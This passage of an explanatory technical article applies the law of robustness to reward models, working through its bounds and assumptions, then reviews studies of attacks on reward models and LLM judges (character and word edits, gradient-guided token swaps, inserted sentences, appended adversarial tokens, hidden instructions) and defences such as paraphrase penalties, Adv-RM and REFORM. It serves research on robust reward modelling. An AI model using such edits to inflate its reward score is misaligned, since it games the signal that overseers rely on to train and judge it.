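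The law's prediction depends on d. Each image has 784 pixels, but digits vary in far fewer independent ways, so Bubeck and Sellke used an "effective dimension" of 15 to 150. With those values, the law predicts that about 1 million to 10 million parameters (nd) are needed, while the classical rule of one parameter per example predicts about 60,000. The law comes closer, though most of the gain in robust accuracy occurred at parameter counts well below its predicted range.

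Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, for good reason. The theorem relates training error to the Lipschitz constant, whereas the experiments measured accuracy on new images under attack. The theorem also uses straight-line distance, while the attacks limited the change to each pixel. Finally, digit labels contain little obvious noise, so Bubeck and Sellke used the error rate of good ordinary models, a few per cent, as the noise level.

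Bubeck and Sellke applied the same reasoning to ImageNet, which they took to have 14 million images of about 200,000 numbers each. They guessed that the effective dimension is about a hundredth of 200,000, or 2,000. The law then implies that a robust network needs 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. The networks that researchers had trained for robustness at the time had 100 million to 1 billion, so perhaps robust ImageNet classifiers didn't exist because nobody had built one large enough.

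This estimate depends heavily on the values used for n and d. Bubeck and Sellke cite a measurement that puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40, though they doubt this is the right quantity for their theorem, since tightly clustered data can behave as if it had a higher dimension. The estimate also uses the full collection of 14 million images, while most classifiers train on a subset of about 1.3 million. The table shows nd for each combination.

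| Dimension used | 1.3 million images | 14 million images |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (measured effective dimension) | 5 × 10⁷ | 6 × 10⁸ |
| 2,000 (Bubeck and Sellke's guess) | 3 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 200,000 (all the numbers in an image) | 3 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10¹² |

If the dimension is 40, the networks of 2021 already had enough parameters, so something else must have made them brittle. The recent LipNeXt classifiers of Hu and colleagues have 1 to 2 billion parameters, which is more than both figures in the first row but less than all the others.

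LipNeXt also shows how the law works when developers fix L in advance. A network with a fixed L can't become steeper to fit its training data, so if it has too few parameters, its training error will stay above the noise level. LipNeXt's improvement on earlier networks of this kind is consistent with the law, but its architecture was new as well as its size, so the improvement may not come from size alone. Its L of 1 also isn't directly comparable with the theorem's L, because the theorem assumes inputs of length about 1.

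Experiments also support the case for size. Bubeck and Sellke cite several that, like the one Gleave mentions, found that size helps an image network's robustness more than it usually helps ordinary accuracy. These results would also fit other explanations, such as larger networks being easier to train against attacks.

### Inputs without isoperimetry

Nobody has shown that photographs satisfy isoperimetry, and text is even less like Gaussian data. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped this assumption and allowed any distribution of inputs within a ball of radius 1. They proved that L must be at least of order ε√(n/p). The factor d is gone because, without isoperimetry, a smooth function's distance from its average need not shrink as the dimension grows. Under this bound, about n parameters could be enough to fit such data smoothly.

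Wu, Huang and Zhang suggest that this fits practice, since researchers had robustly fitted CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, with about a million parameters, and ImageNet with 10 million to 100 million. That is about 20 parameters per image for CIFAR-10 and 1 to 10 for ImageNet. But we can't tell from these counts whether d belongs in the formula, because the original law would also permit a smooth fit to CIFAR-10 at that size if the effective dimension were about 20. Bubeck and Sellke also disagree that ImageNet has been robustly fitted.

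Wu, Huang and Zhang also proved that, for any family of functions and any number of parameters, fitting below the noise level requires an L of order at least ε·n^(1/d). With enough data in a bounded space, some examples with conflicting noise must lie close together, and any function that fits them has to be steep. Ignoring ε, 10 billion examples require an L of about 10 in 10 dimensions, but only about 1.3 in 100 dimensions. The bound therefore matters only if the data are very plentiful or their dimension is very low. In such cases, they suggest using less data or padding the inputs with extra coordinates. Using less data lowers the bound, but it may also make the model's predictions worse.

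Some distributions fall between arbitrary data and isoperimetric data. They have somewhat heavier tails, so large departures from the average are rare but not as rare as for a Gaussian. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves that the original rate √(nd/p) still holds for them if the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most 61 times the number of examples. If that factor is 20, p can be only about three times n, so the result doesn't apply to heavily overparameterised models. Peter also shows that the condition can't be dropped entirely, because the law fails in a constructed example with an enormous family of functions. That example is so extreme that the real threshold could be far above 61.

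### How large the constants are

Peter also worked out explicit constants for the original setting. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits ε below the noise level has

L ≥ (ε/512) · √(nd/(cQ)), where Q = p · log(48WJ/ε) + log(16/δ),

provided that nε² is at least 4,096 · log(16/δ). The symbols W, J and c have the same meanings as before.

Suppose n and p are both 10 million, d is 1,000, ε is 0.1, c is 1 and the logarithm multiplying p is 20. The simple formula ε√(nd/p) gives about 3.2, but the explicit bound gives 0.0014, which is too low to rule out anything of interest. The constants in the proof are not optimised, and a sharper proof could probably raise the figure a good deal. The theorem does firmly establish how L scales with n, d and p. But multiplying n by d to get a required number of parameters, as in the ImageNet estimate, treats all the constants and logarithms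 as if they were 1.

The same paper relaxes several other assumptions. If the data are a mixture, the bound can use the average of the components' isoperimetry constants instead of the worst one, which the earlier version needed. The examples can also form a Markov chain, where each depends on the past only through the one before it. The proof also works for inputs that aren't lists of numbers, as long as there is a distance defined between them. In that case, d is replaced by a number that describes how tightly smooth functions concentrate around their averages.

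In principle, this generality covers texts with an edit distance, but someone would first have to show that smooth functions of real text concentrate in the required way under that distance. Bubeck and Sellke had already identified proving such concentration as the main difficulty in moving beyond ordinary distance, since the proof itself carries over easily.

### Logistic loss

The original theorem measures fit by squared error, but classifiers and preference models usually train on a logarithmic loss. Bubeck and Sellke sketched an extension to other losses for models with a single output. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) gives a more direct proof that also covers models with several outputs.

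Bregman divergences are a family of losses that includes squared error, cross-entropy and the logistic loss. Each comes from a convex function φ, and the loss for predicting b when the answer is a is the gap at a between φ and its tangent line at b:

φ(a) − φ(b) − φ′(b)(a − b).

Choosing φ(a) = a² gives squared error. For every loss in the family, the best prediction is the average label given the input, so the noise level depends on the data and the loss but not on the model. If one binary label in ten is randomly wrong, even the best predictor has an average logistic loss of about 0.33, so a model with a training loss of 0.20 is below the noise level and has fitted some of the errors.

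For a model with K outputs, the bound of Das and colleagues is of order (ε/K)√(nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor and constants that depend on the loss. For squared error, Peter later improved the dependence on K from 1/K to 1/√K.

With the logistic loss, the function in the theorem is the predicted probability, not the log-odds. The logistic function's slope is at most 1/4, so the probability changes at most a quarter as fast as the log-odds. Any lower bound on the probability's Lipschitz constant therefore implies one four times as large for the log-odds, and likewise for a preference classifier's score gap.

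### Distance to the decision boundary

A classifier that outputs only a label has no useful Lipschitz constant, because the label jumps between values. The Lipschitz constant of the score behind the label can't replace it, because it changes whenever someone rescales the score. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier's decision changes. They call this average distance "class stability".

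For a finite family of classifiers, they define p as the logarithm of its size, which plays the same role as the number of parameters. Suppose that p is at least n, that even the best classifier in the family makes some errors on the whole population, and that one of its members has a training error clearly below that minimum. Under mild conditions on the shape of the decision regions, its class stability can be at most of order

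(1/ε) · √(p/(nd)).

This limit is the reciprocal of the earlier bound. With 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, and ignoring ε and constants, the average distance can be at most 0.1 when p is 10,000 and at most 1 when p is a million. Without the mild conditions, the limit is the weaker p/(n√d).

Real networks form infinite families, for which von Berg and colleagues use a slightly different measure. They divide the size of the score at each input by the score's Lipschitz constant and average over inputs. This ratio is the classifier's counterpart of the safe radius m/L, so their version of the law limits the average safe radius directly, whereas the original constrains only L.

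The experiments testing this idea used networks of different widths, all trained to at least 99% accuracy on their training images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. Each image's distance to the decision boundary was estimated by attacking it with larger and larger changes until the network's label flipped. The average distance grew with width and then levelled off, much as test accuracy did. The weight norms often used to measure a network's complexity did not follow this pattern. The average distance did so even in networks built from step functions, whose scores change in jumps.

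These experiments support the general trend but not the exact formula. An attack can miss a closer boundary, so the measured distances may be too large. The fully connected networks also reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Two-layer networks with unbounded weights

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem grew out of a conjecture about two-layer networks. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that a two-layer network with m neurons that fits n random labels must have an L of at least order √(n/m), however large its weights. Such a network has about md parameters, so this is the same rate as √(nd/p). The theorem requires bounded weights, so it left the conjecture open for networks with unbounded weights.

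*A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) closed most of that gap. The proof covers piecewise-linear activations, including ReLU, which outputs 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its bound matches the conjecture up to one logarithmic factor when inputs are Gaussian or spread evenly over a sphere.

No finite grid can cover the parameter space when weights can be of unlimited size, so Shmalo covers the functions themselves. Each ReLU neuron puts a kink in the function along a flat surface, and kinks on different surfaces can't cancel. If the function's slope never exceeds L, the slope can change by at most 2L across a kink. Shmalo can therefore rewrite the function with kinks of bounded size, however large the original weights, and cover the rewritten functions with a finite grid. The bound depends on the number of distinct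 kinks, so redundant neurons don't help. The argument doesn't extend to smooth activations, which have no kinks, and Bubeck and Sellke's counterexample rules out a similar result for three layers.

### Enough parameters do not guarantee smoothness

All these results give only necessary conditions. The bump construction shows that smooth fits exist once there are enough parameters, but training may still find a steep fit.

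Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, proved that this can happen. They studied two simplified neural network models, both trained until they fit the data exactly. They measured sensitivity at a new input by multiplying the slope of the output there by the length of the input. This product indicates how much the output can change when an attacker moves the input by a small fraction of its length. In a robust model, the product stays bounded as the amount of data grows.

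One of the models, a random features model, is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so training adjusts only the output layer. Its sensitivity grows at least as fast as the sixth root of the number of examples, no matter how many neurons it has. This lower bound doubles with 64 times as much data. The universal law would allow a robust fit once there are enough neurons, but ordinary training never produces one. The proof requires the number of examples to be small relative to d^1.5, and it excludes activations with an average slope of zero, such as x². In the experiments, x² gave much lower sensitivity than tanh, a common S-shaped activation.

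The other model is the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a two-layer network by treating its output as linear in small changes to the starting weights. If the activation is symmetric about zero, the sensitivity is of order √(nd/p), the lowest possible under the universal law, and the model becomes robust once p exceeds nd. Whether extra parameters help therefore depends on the architecture and the activation. Both models are much simpler than a modern network, so we can't tell from these results which of the two behaviours a large transformer would have.

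A large L also doesn't mean that a typical input is fragile. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy data even if its average squared slope is exponentially small. Such a function is almost flat nearly everywhere and has narrow spikes. The results of Bombari and colleagues are more informative here because they hold for a typical new input. Those of von Berg and colleagues are also more informative because they concern an average over inputs.

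Developers care most about robust error on new data, which Bubeck and Sellke left as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, made a start for squared error. Suppose an attacker may move each input by up to ρ. If a model's ordinary training error is E, its training error under attack is at most (√E + Lρ)², because the attack can move each output by no more than Lρ. Its error on new data under attack is at least the noise level σ², since no model can predict noise it hasn't seen. The gap between the two is therefore at least

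σ² − (√E + Lρ)².

In the earlier example with flipped labels, σ² is 0.36 and the training error is 0.20. With L = 1 and ρ = 0.05, the error under attack is at least 0.11 higher on new data than on the training data. A smooth model that has fitted noise will therefore look more robust on its training data than it is on new data. With L = 3, the guaranteed gap is almost zero, but only because the model may also do badly under attack on the training data.

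From this gap, More and colleagues derived a lower bound on L of order n^(1/d), the same as the bound of Wu, Huang and Zhang that holds at every model size. For functions with low error, their bound also depends on ρ. Neither of their results includes the number of parameters, which they expect to appear only under a further assumption such as isoperimetry. Their analysis therefore can't show whether a larger model would make fewer errors under attack on new data.

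## Is model size what reward models lack?

The law of robustness can explain why reward models are brittle only if its assumptions hold for them, and each is doubtful. The law assumes that the comparisons are noisy and independent, that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, and that the model's training error is below the noise level. It is also unclear which values of n, d and p to use, because most of a reward model's parameters were largely learned before it was trained on comparisons.

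### Whether reward models fit the noise

The law does not apply to a model that stops training at the noise level, whatever its size, and reward models train only briefly. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), they are commonly trained for a single pass over the comparisons, though several recent projects got strong results from two or more. In Cohere's technical report *Command A* (2025), reward models tended to memorise so much that performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), however, accuracy on held-out pairs had not fallen much even after five passes.

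The finished model's loss on its own training pairs would settle the question. Held-out accuracy can't, because a model can memorise noise and still rank new pairs well. The loss that developers log during a single training pass can't either, because the model scores each pair before learning from it, so the logged loss measures performance on new pairs.

The noise level depends on the data. If one label in five goes against the annotator's usual preference, as repeat judgements suggested, even the best predictor has an average logistic loss of 0.50 and agrees with only 80% of the labels. A reward model that agreed with 90% of the labels in a large training set would then have learned some of the noise.

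Curated data can be much cleaner. Noise sets a minimum loss that no model can beat on new pairs, so any model's held-out loss is an upper limit on the noise level. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on two public preference sets and got a held-out loss of 0.157. If labels were flipped at random at a constant rate, that rate could be at most about 4%. The estimate is rough, partly because their training loss weights some pairs more than others, but it suggests that such data contain little noise to fit.

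The way developers make the labels also affects how noisy they are. Some of the targets for *Command A*'s reward model are probabilities, such as 0.5 for a tied pair. If five people vote on a pair and the target is the share of votes, its variance is a fifth of a single vote's. One of the training sets in *RewardBench 2* consists of 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o. If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair, the noise level is zero, even if many verdicts are wrong. The judge's mistakes are then part of the function that the reward model is learning, and the law does not apply.

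### Whether text satisfies isoperimetry

Isoperimetry requires every smooth function to be almost constant across the data. The length of an answer is a smooth function under edit distance, because one edit changes it by at most one character. But answers range from a word to several pages, so their length is far from constant and they don't satisfy isoperimetry.

Embedding distance may do better, which a simple measurement can test. Peter derives that if isoperimetry holds with constant c, a function with Lipschitz constant L has a variance of at most 4cL²/d. Measuring the variance of any one smooth function therefore gives an upper limit on d/c. Suppose that embeddings have length 1 and that one direction separates code from prose, with a standard deviation of 0.2 along it. The position along that direction has L = 1 and a variance of 0.04, so d/c can be at most 100, even if the embedding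 has 4,096 coordinates. If the embeddings were spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, the standard deviation along each would be about 0.016.

One remedy is to treat code and prose as separate components of a mixture, which the theorem allows. But Peter's version for mixtures with m components requires

nε² ≥ 4,096 · m · log(16m/δ),

where ε is how far the training error falls below the noise level and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With 80,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, this permits at most two components, even if ε has its largest possible value of 1. With 26 million comparisons and ε = 0.1, it permits eight. Preference data mix many languages, subjects and kinds of task, so eight components are unlikely to be enough.

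Peter's extension to heavier-tailed distributions doesn't help here either, because with 80,000 comparisons it only covers models with up to about 4.9 million parameters. Wu, Huang and Zhang proved a bound that doesn't assume isoperimetry, but its factor √(n/p) is only 0.003 for 80,000 comparisons and 8 billion parameters.

### Comparisons that share a prompt

Preference sets often contain several comparisons for the same prompt, and these are not independent. If every prompt has four comparisons, the data can be split into four groups, each with one comparison per prompt. The comparisons within a group are then independent if the prompts are. At least one group has a training error no higher than the overall average. Applying the theorem to that group replaces n with n/4, which only halves the bound on L.

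Peter's result for Markov chains doesn't help here because it caps the complexity term Q, which always exceeds the number of parameters. With 80,000 comparisons, the cap is about 30.

Shared annotators are a more serious problem. The proof assumes that errors in different labels are unrelated, but one person may label thousands of pairs and make the same kind of error throughout. If an annotator always favours bullet points, a model can fit all those labels with one smooth feature. This takes much less steepness than fitting thousands of unrelated errors, so counting every comparison overstates what the law requires.

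### Counting parameters after pretraining

In the theorem, p is the number of parameters that training can adjust. Fine-tuning all of an 8-billion-parameter model adjusts 8 billion parameters, while training only the final scoring layer may adjust 4,096. Low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to a frozen model, might have 40 million. With 80,000 comparisons and d = 8,192, √(nd/p) is 0.29 for the full model, 4 for the adapters and 400 for the scoring layer.

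The last figure is less worrying than it looks, because 4,096 weights can't fit much of the noise in 80,000 comparisons. In ordinary linear regression they would fit about 5% of it, so the factor ε in the bound would be small.

Counting the pretraining data towards n would make n enormous. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that the Qwen2.5 language models were trained on 18 trillion tokens. That is about 1,300 tokens per parameter for the 14-billion-parameter version. A model can't memorise the noise in most of that text, so the law reveals little about pretraining.

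Pretraining still affects the Lipschitz constant, which describes the whole path from text to score, including any steepness that the reward model inherits from the language model. The law sets a lower limit on the steepness needed to fit noisy comparisons, and the inherited steepness could be far larger than that limit.

### Putting numbers into the formula

One example is a reward model with 8 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons, about the size of Skywork's public preference set. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the alternative to Bradley–Terry models, trained a model of this size with two passes over Skywork's data. Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on a much larger set of 26 million comparisons.

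One candidate for d is an effective dimension of 100, which matches the example with code and prose. Another is 8,192, which comes from reducing each of the two answers to one embedding of 4,096 numbers. A third is about 4.1 million, which comes from keeping a separate embedding for every token, with 500 tokens per answer.

The table shows √(nd/p) for each choice, with ε and all constants set to 1. The "guaranteed" columns use Peter's explicit bound, including its factor of ε/512, setting c and ε to 1 and the logarithm in Q to 20. The theorem allows ε to be at most 1, so real guarantees would be smaller.

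| Dimension d | 80,000 pairs: √(nd/p) | 80,000 pairs: guaranteed | 26 million pairs: √(nd/p) | 26 million pairs: guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.00001 | 0.57 | 0.0002 |
| 8,192 | 0.29 | 0.0001 | 5.2 | 0.002 |
| 4.1 million | 6.4 | 0.003 | 115 | 0.05 |

Here L is for the predicted preference, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The scalar reward model's L must be at least √2 times as large. Two unrelated inputs are about 1.4 apart, so any model that confidently prefers the first answer on one and the second answer on the other must have an L of at least about 1.4. The guaranteed values are all far below that, so they rule out nothing of interest.

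For 80,000 comparisons, the guarantee may not apply. At 95% confidence, it requires ε to be at least 0.54, and ε can't exceed the noise level. If 10% of the labels are randomly flipped, the noise level is 0.36, which is too low. If 20% are flipped, the noise level is 0.64, and the guarantee applies only if the model's training error is 0.10 or less.

If a sharper proof could bring the constants close to 1, whether reward models are too small would depend on d. In the row for 4.1 million dimensions, replacing one of the 1,000 tokens moves the input by about 0.045. With an L of 6.4, that changes the prediction by at most 0.29, but with an L of 115 it could reverse the prediction completely. Reaching an L of about 1 on 26 million comparisons would take 2.6 billion parameters if d is 100, which current reward models have, but 213 billion if d is 8,192.

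Von Berg and colleagues proved a law for classifiers that leads to a similar conclusion. They suggest that the law suits transformers because it doesn't require a finite Lipschitz constant, which ordinary attention lacks. With d = 8,192 and constants of 1, the average distance to the decision boundary can be at most 3.5 for 80,000 comparisons, which is no restriction when unrelated inputs are 1.4 apart. For 26 million comparisons the limit is 0.19, which would be a restriction.

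There is also reason to think that size might not be enough. The bound of order n^(1/d), which holds at every model size, is about 5.5 for 26 million comparisons if the effective dimension is only 10. In that case, adding parameters could not make a model smooth if it fitted the noise.

Bubeck and Sellke's lookup-table construction would fit 80,000 comparisons smoothly with about 655 million stored numbers, if the embeddings of different comparisons were well separated. Many reward models are larger than that. But real preference sets may contain near-duplicates with opposite labels, and the construction gives no reason to expect ordinary training to find such a fit. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a reward model of present size can be smooth.

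### Reward models of different sizes

If reward models are brittle because they are too small, larger ones trained on the same data should be more robust. Wu and colleagues found that models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters had similar drops in accuracy on reWordBench, but those models differed in design and training data as well as size.

Tamber and colleagues made a closer comparison using three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, all trained on the 26 million comparisons. They took rejected answers that the models had correctly scored below the preferred ones, and edited each until it outscored the preferred answer or 512 steps had passed. Each step tried 256 variants and kept the best. One attack made simple changes to characters and words, a second used the model's gradients to choose replacement tokens, and a third took replacements from a language model that fills in blanks. In a separate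 test, they inserted an unrelated sentence into the preferred answer and counted how often its score rose.

The table gives the success rate of each attack, with the average number of steps in brackets. Failed attacks count as 512 steps.

| Attack | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character and word edits | 86.0% (198) | 57.3% (347) | 84.0% (215) |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 86.3% (230) | 68.3% (308) | 88.0% (166) |
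| Fill-in-the-blank swaps | 95.0% (111) | 89.7% (180) | 93.7% (118) |
| Inserted sentence | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

The 3-billion-parameter model was the hardest to fool in all three editing attacks. The largest model did about as well as the smallest, and the inserted sentence raised the scores it gave most often. These attacks go well beyond small changes, since hundreds of edits can turn an answer into nonsense. But the number of steps still shows how much editing a ranking can withstand, and that number did not rise steadily with model size.

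Some of this pattern could be due to chance, because there is only one model of each size. In FAR.AI's 2024 paper *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, random factors such as the choice of training checkpoint sometimes affected robustness more than a tenfold change in size. The researchers attributed this to training having many possible solutions that do equally well on clean data, only some of which are robust.

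Tamber and colleagues also ran the attacks on a 3-billion-parameter reward model that they had trained from the same language model as Skywork's, but on a much smaller set of comparisons. Character and word edits fooled it 93.3% of the time, in 98 steps on average, compared with 57.3% and 347 steps for Skywork's. If both models had fitted the noise in their data, the law's lower bound on L would be higher for Skywork's model, yet that model was much harder to fool. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the models may not have fitted the noise, and Skywork's may have wider score gaps. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the ratio of parameters to data is what limits robustness in practice.

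### Language-model classifiers

Howe and colleagues extended FAR.AI's early experiments to a much wider range of models. They fine-tuned language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters to classify text, using 20,000 examples per task. The main attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, adds ten tokens to the end of a text and uses the model's gradients to improve them step by step.

Among models without robust training, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in the Pythia family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the attack succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was judging which of two words was longer, size made no apparent difference.

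Two of the tasks, helpfulness and harmlessness, came from Anthropic's preference comparisons, so they are the closest to reward modelling. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models seemed somewhat more robust on harmlessness but not clearly so on helpfulness. The classifiers were weak on both tasks. On clean text, the smallest and largest models were about 59% to 71% accurate.

Size helped more after the models trained on attacked examples. Larger models needed fewer of these examples to reach the same robustness, but each example took more computation, so smaller models needed less computation overall. Larger models also generalised better when the attacker moved the tokens from the end of the text to 90% of the way through. No model reliably withstood the attack when the tokens came at the beginning.

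At every model size, doubling both sides' computation favored the attacker. That advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that large enough models might take more computation to attack than to defend. They are extrapolating from models with at most 12 billion parameters on one spam task.

Results from other work on language models are similarly mixed. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) found that attacks succeeded less often on larger BERT and RoBERTa models but more often on larger GPT-2 models. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which studied attempts to make chat models give harmful answers, found that larger models took more effort to attack but were not consistently harder to break.

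Size seems to help more against edits that aren't tailored to the model. *FLUKE* (2025) applied fixed kinds of edit to maths problems and measured how often they disrupted three Llama 3.1 models. For spelling changes, the rate was 10% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% for those with 70 billion and 405 billion. For changes involving negation, the rates were much higher, at 22%, 17% and 18% from the smallest model to the largest. A larger model may therefore handle typos better but still fail on changes that require careful reading.

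Image models show a clearer benefit from size. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the average success rate of attacks fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. But that average covers changes such as random noise, masks and corrupted pictures, so it also measures robustness to accidental changes more than robustness to a determined search for inputs that fool the model.

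### More computation for each judgement

A language model acting as a judge can also use more computation by reasoning before it gives a verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested this by telling judges to answer without explaining themselves first. Their verdicts generally became less consistent on both easy and hard comparisons. On the hard ones, Qwen3-30B's consistency worsened by 52%, but stronger models such as DeepSeek-V3 stayed about as consistent or improved.

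Reasoning can also mislead a judge. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found that reasoning helped most with maths and code, where the judge has to check intermediate steps. It made little difference on simple factual questions, and in some cases it led the judge to weigh irrelevant considerations and reach a worse verdict. A judge that looks for more things to assess might give weight to a harmless change of wording.

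The evidence on deliberate attacks comes from a different setting. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), longer reasoning made smaller open models better at resisting instructions hidden in their input. When attackers could read the reasoning, longer reasoning made the models less robust because it gave attackers more to exploit. A policy in preference training normally sees only the judge's score, which helps protect the judge. But the policy also writes the text that the judge reasons about, and some of the attacks in that study worked even when the reasoning was hidden.

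## What robust training gains and costs

Larger reward models aren't reliably more robust, so developers can try changing how a model is trained or repairing it after training. Both approaches reduce preference flips on at least some edits. Their value depends on whether the benefit extends to edits not used in training and whether the model still ranks ordinary answers as well as before.

### Penalising score differences between paraphrases

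Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. Their training set, HelpSteer2, contains human ratings of single answers instead of comparisons. For a prompt x, an answer a with rating y, and a paraphrase ã written by a language model, the loss is

(s(x, a) − y)² + α · (s(x, a) − s(x, ã))².

The first term rewards matching the rating, and the second penalises any difference between the two scores. The weight α was 10 in the main experiments. If an answer has a rating of 4, and the model scores it 4 but scores its paraphrase 3, the loss is 10, all from the second term. Scoring both versions 3.5 would cut the loss to 0.25, so the loss favours consistent scores even when they make the original's score less accurate.

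The table compares this model with one trained in the standard way, with the standard model's figure first in each cell. The drops are in percentage points, either averaged over reWordBench's edits or for paraphrasing alone.

| RewardBench section | Accuracy, unedited | Accuracy, edited | Drop, all edits | Drop, paraphrase only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 | 5.0 → 1.4 |
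| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 | 6.6 → 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 | 11.8 → 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 | 4.9 → 5.5 |

The drops shrank in every category, but partly because the regularised model was less accurate on the unedited items to begin with. On Chat, this lower starting accuracy accounts for 3.1 of the 7.4 points by which the drop shrank, and on Chat Hard it accounts for more than half of the reduction. On Safety it accounts for all of it, because accuracy on edited items also fell. Wu and colleagues suggest that Safety accuracy fell because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples, but it has no explicit coding or arithmetic examples either, and Reasoning improved.

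On two of the four sections, the penalty helped least against paraphrasing, even though the model was trained on paraphrases. The drop from paraphrasing barely changed on Chat Hard and grew slightly on Reasoning. One possible reason is that reWordBench paraphrases both prompts and answers, while the training data included only paraphrased answers. Wu and colleagues had also tried paraphrasing prompts during training, but that worked less well in early experiments.

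A simpler alternative is to add each paraphrase to the training data with the original answer's rating. This reduced the drops about half as much as the explicit penalty did, so the penalty's benefit doesn't come only from the extra data. The ratings also help the penalty work by fixing the scale of the scores. A model trained on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss could reduce such a penalty partly by shrinking all its scores, which wouldn't prevent any flips.

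### Training on answers found by an attack

Paraphrase regularisation requires developers to choose the edits in advance, while adversarial training searches for inputs that the current reward model gets wrong and adds them to the training data.

Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, uses two reward models, the target and a second one that serves as a check. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model to write answers that the target overrates. If the target scores an answer above the average for ordinary answers to that prompt, the attacker's reward is

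s₁ − λ · s₂,

where s₁ is the target's score, s₂ is the other model's score, and λ is between 8 and 12. Answers below the threshold always earn less. The large λ steers the attacker towards answers that the second model considers bad, and away from good answers that the target merely likes more. For example, an answer with scores of 3 and 1 and an answer with scores of 1 and −1 show the same disagreement. With λ = 10, the first earns −7 and the second earns 11.

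Bukharin and colleagues then keep only the answers on which the two models disagree by at least 1.96 standard deviations more than their average disagreement on ordinary answers. They use each one as the rejected answer in a new comparison, where the preferred answer is an ordinary one that the target scored above average. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, then attack that model and repeat the process.

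No person checks these labels, so the method relies on the assumption that strong disagreement means a bad answer. In a simulation where a third reward model stood in for human judgement, disagreement correlated with quality at −0.70 among the attacker's answers, but at only −0.05 among ordinary answers. The assumption therefore seems reasonable for the extreme cases that Adv-RM selects, but the method will miss any bad answer that both models score too highly. Adv-RM also needs about three times as much computation as ordinary preference training. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the attacker's answers.

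REFORM, from Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, searches for answers that a reward model scores wrongly, without needing a second reward model. To find good answers with low scores, it uses a language model trained on preference comparisons to write answers that people prefer. At each step, the language model proposes its most likely next tokens, and the search chooses among them by how low the reward model scores the answer so far, with an extra term meant to keep the text fluent. To find bad answers with high scores, it uses a language model trained on the same comparisons with the labels reversed, and chooses the tokens that lead to the highest reward score. Reward models learn to score complete answers, so their scores for unfinished ones are only a rough guide.

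Pathmanathan and Huang run this search only for the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model has the lowest loss, because earlier work suggested that such pairs influence training most. They keep a new answer only if it reverses the ranking of its pair, then add the pair with the correct label and retrain. On Anthropic's comparisons, this increased the training set from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. A label is correct only if the language model wrote the kind of answer it was trained to write. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 judged whether it had in a separate evaluation, but people didn't relabel the answers.

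Adv-RM and REFORM both generate whole new answers, so neither trains directly on small edits. Tamber and colleagues train on small edits that are made in a single step and take little compute. Some insert, delete or swap characters and words. Others substitute tokens chosen using the model's gradients, or insert an unrelated sentence. If an edited answer scores higher than the original, the loss increases by the square of the difference, but there is no penalty if it scores lower. This protects against edits that inflate a bad answer's score, but not against edits that lower a good answer's score, which can also flip a ranking.

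They also tried projected gradient descent, which shifts the token embeddings a small distance in the direction that most increases the loss, then trains on both the shifted and original versions. Of these methods, it comes closest to enlarging the safe radius directly, but it does so only around the training examples and provides no guarantee.

### Separating content from style

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) base their method, Crome, on the view that brittleness comes from spurious features in the preference data. There may be too many of these features to list, so the researchers ask a language model what should determine quality for a given question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of those respects while changing as little else as possible. Each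 rewrite forms a new comparison with the original.

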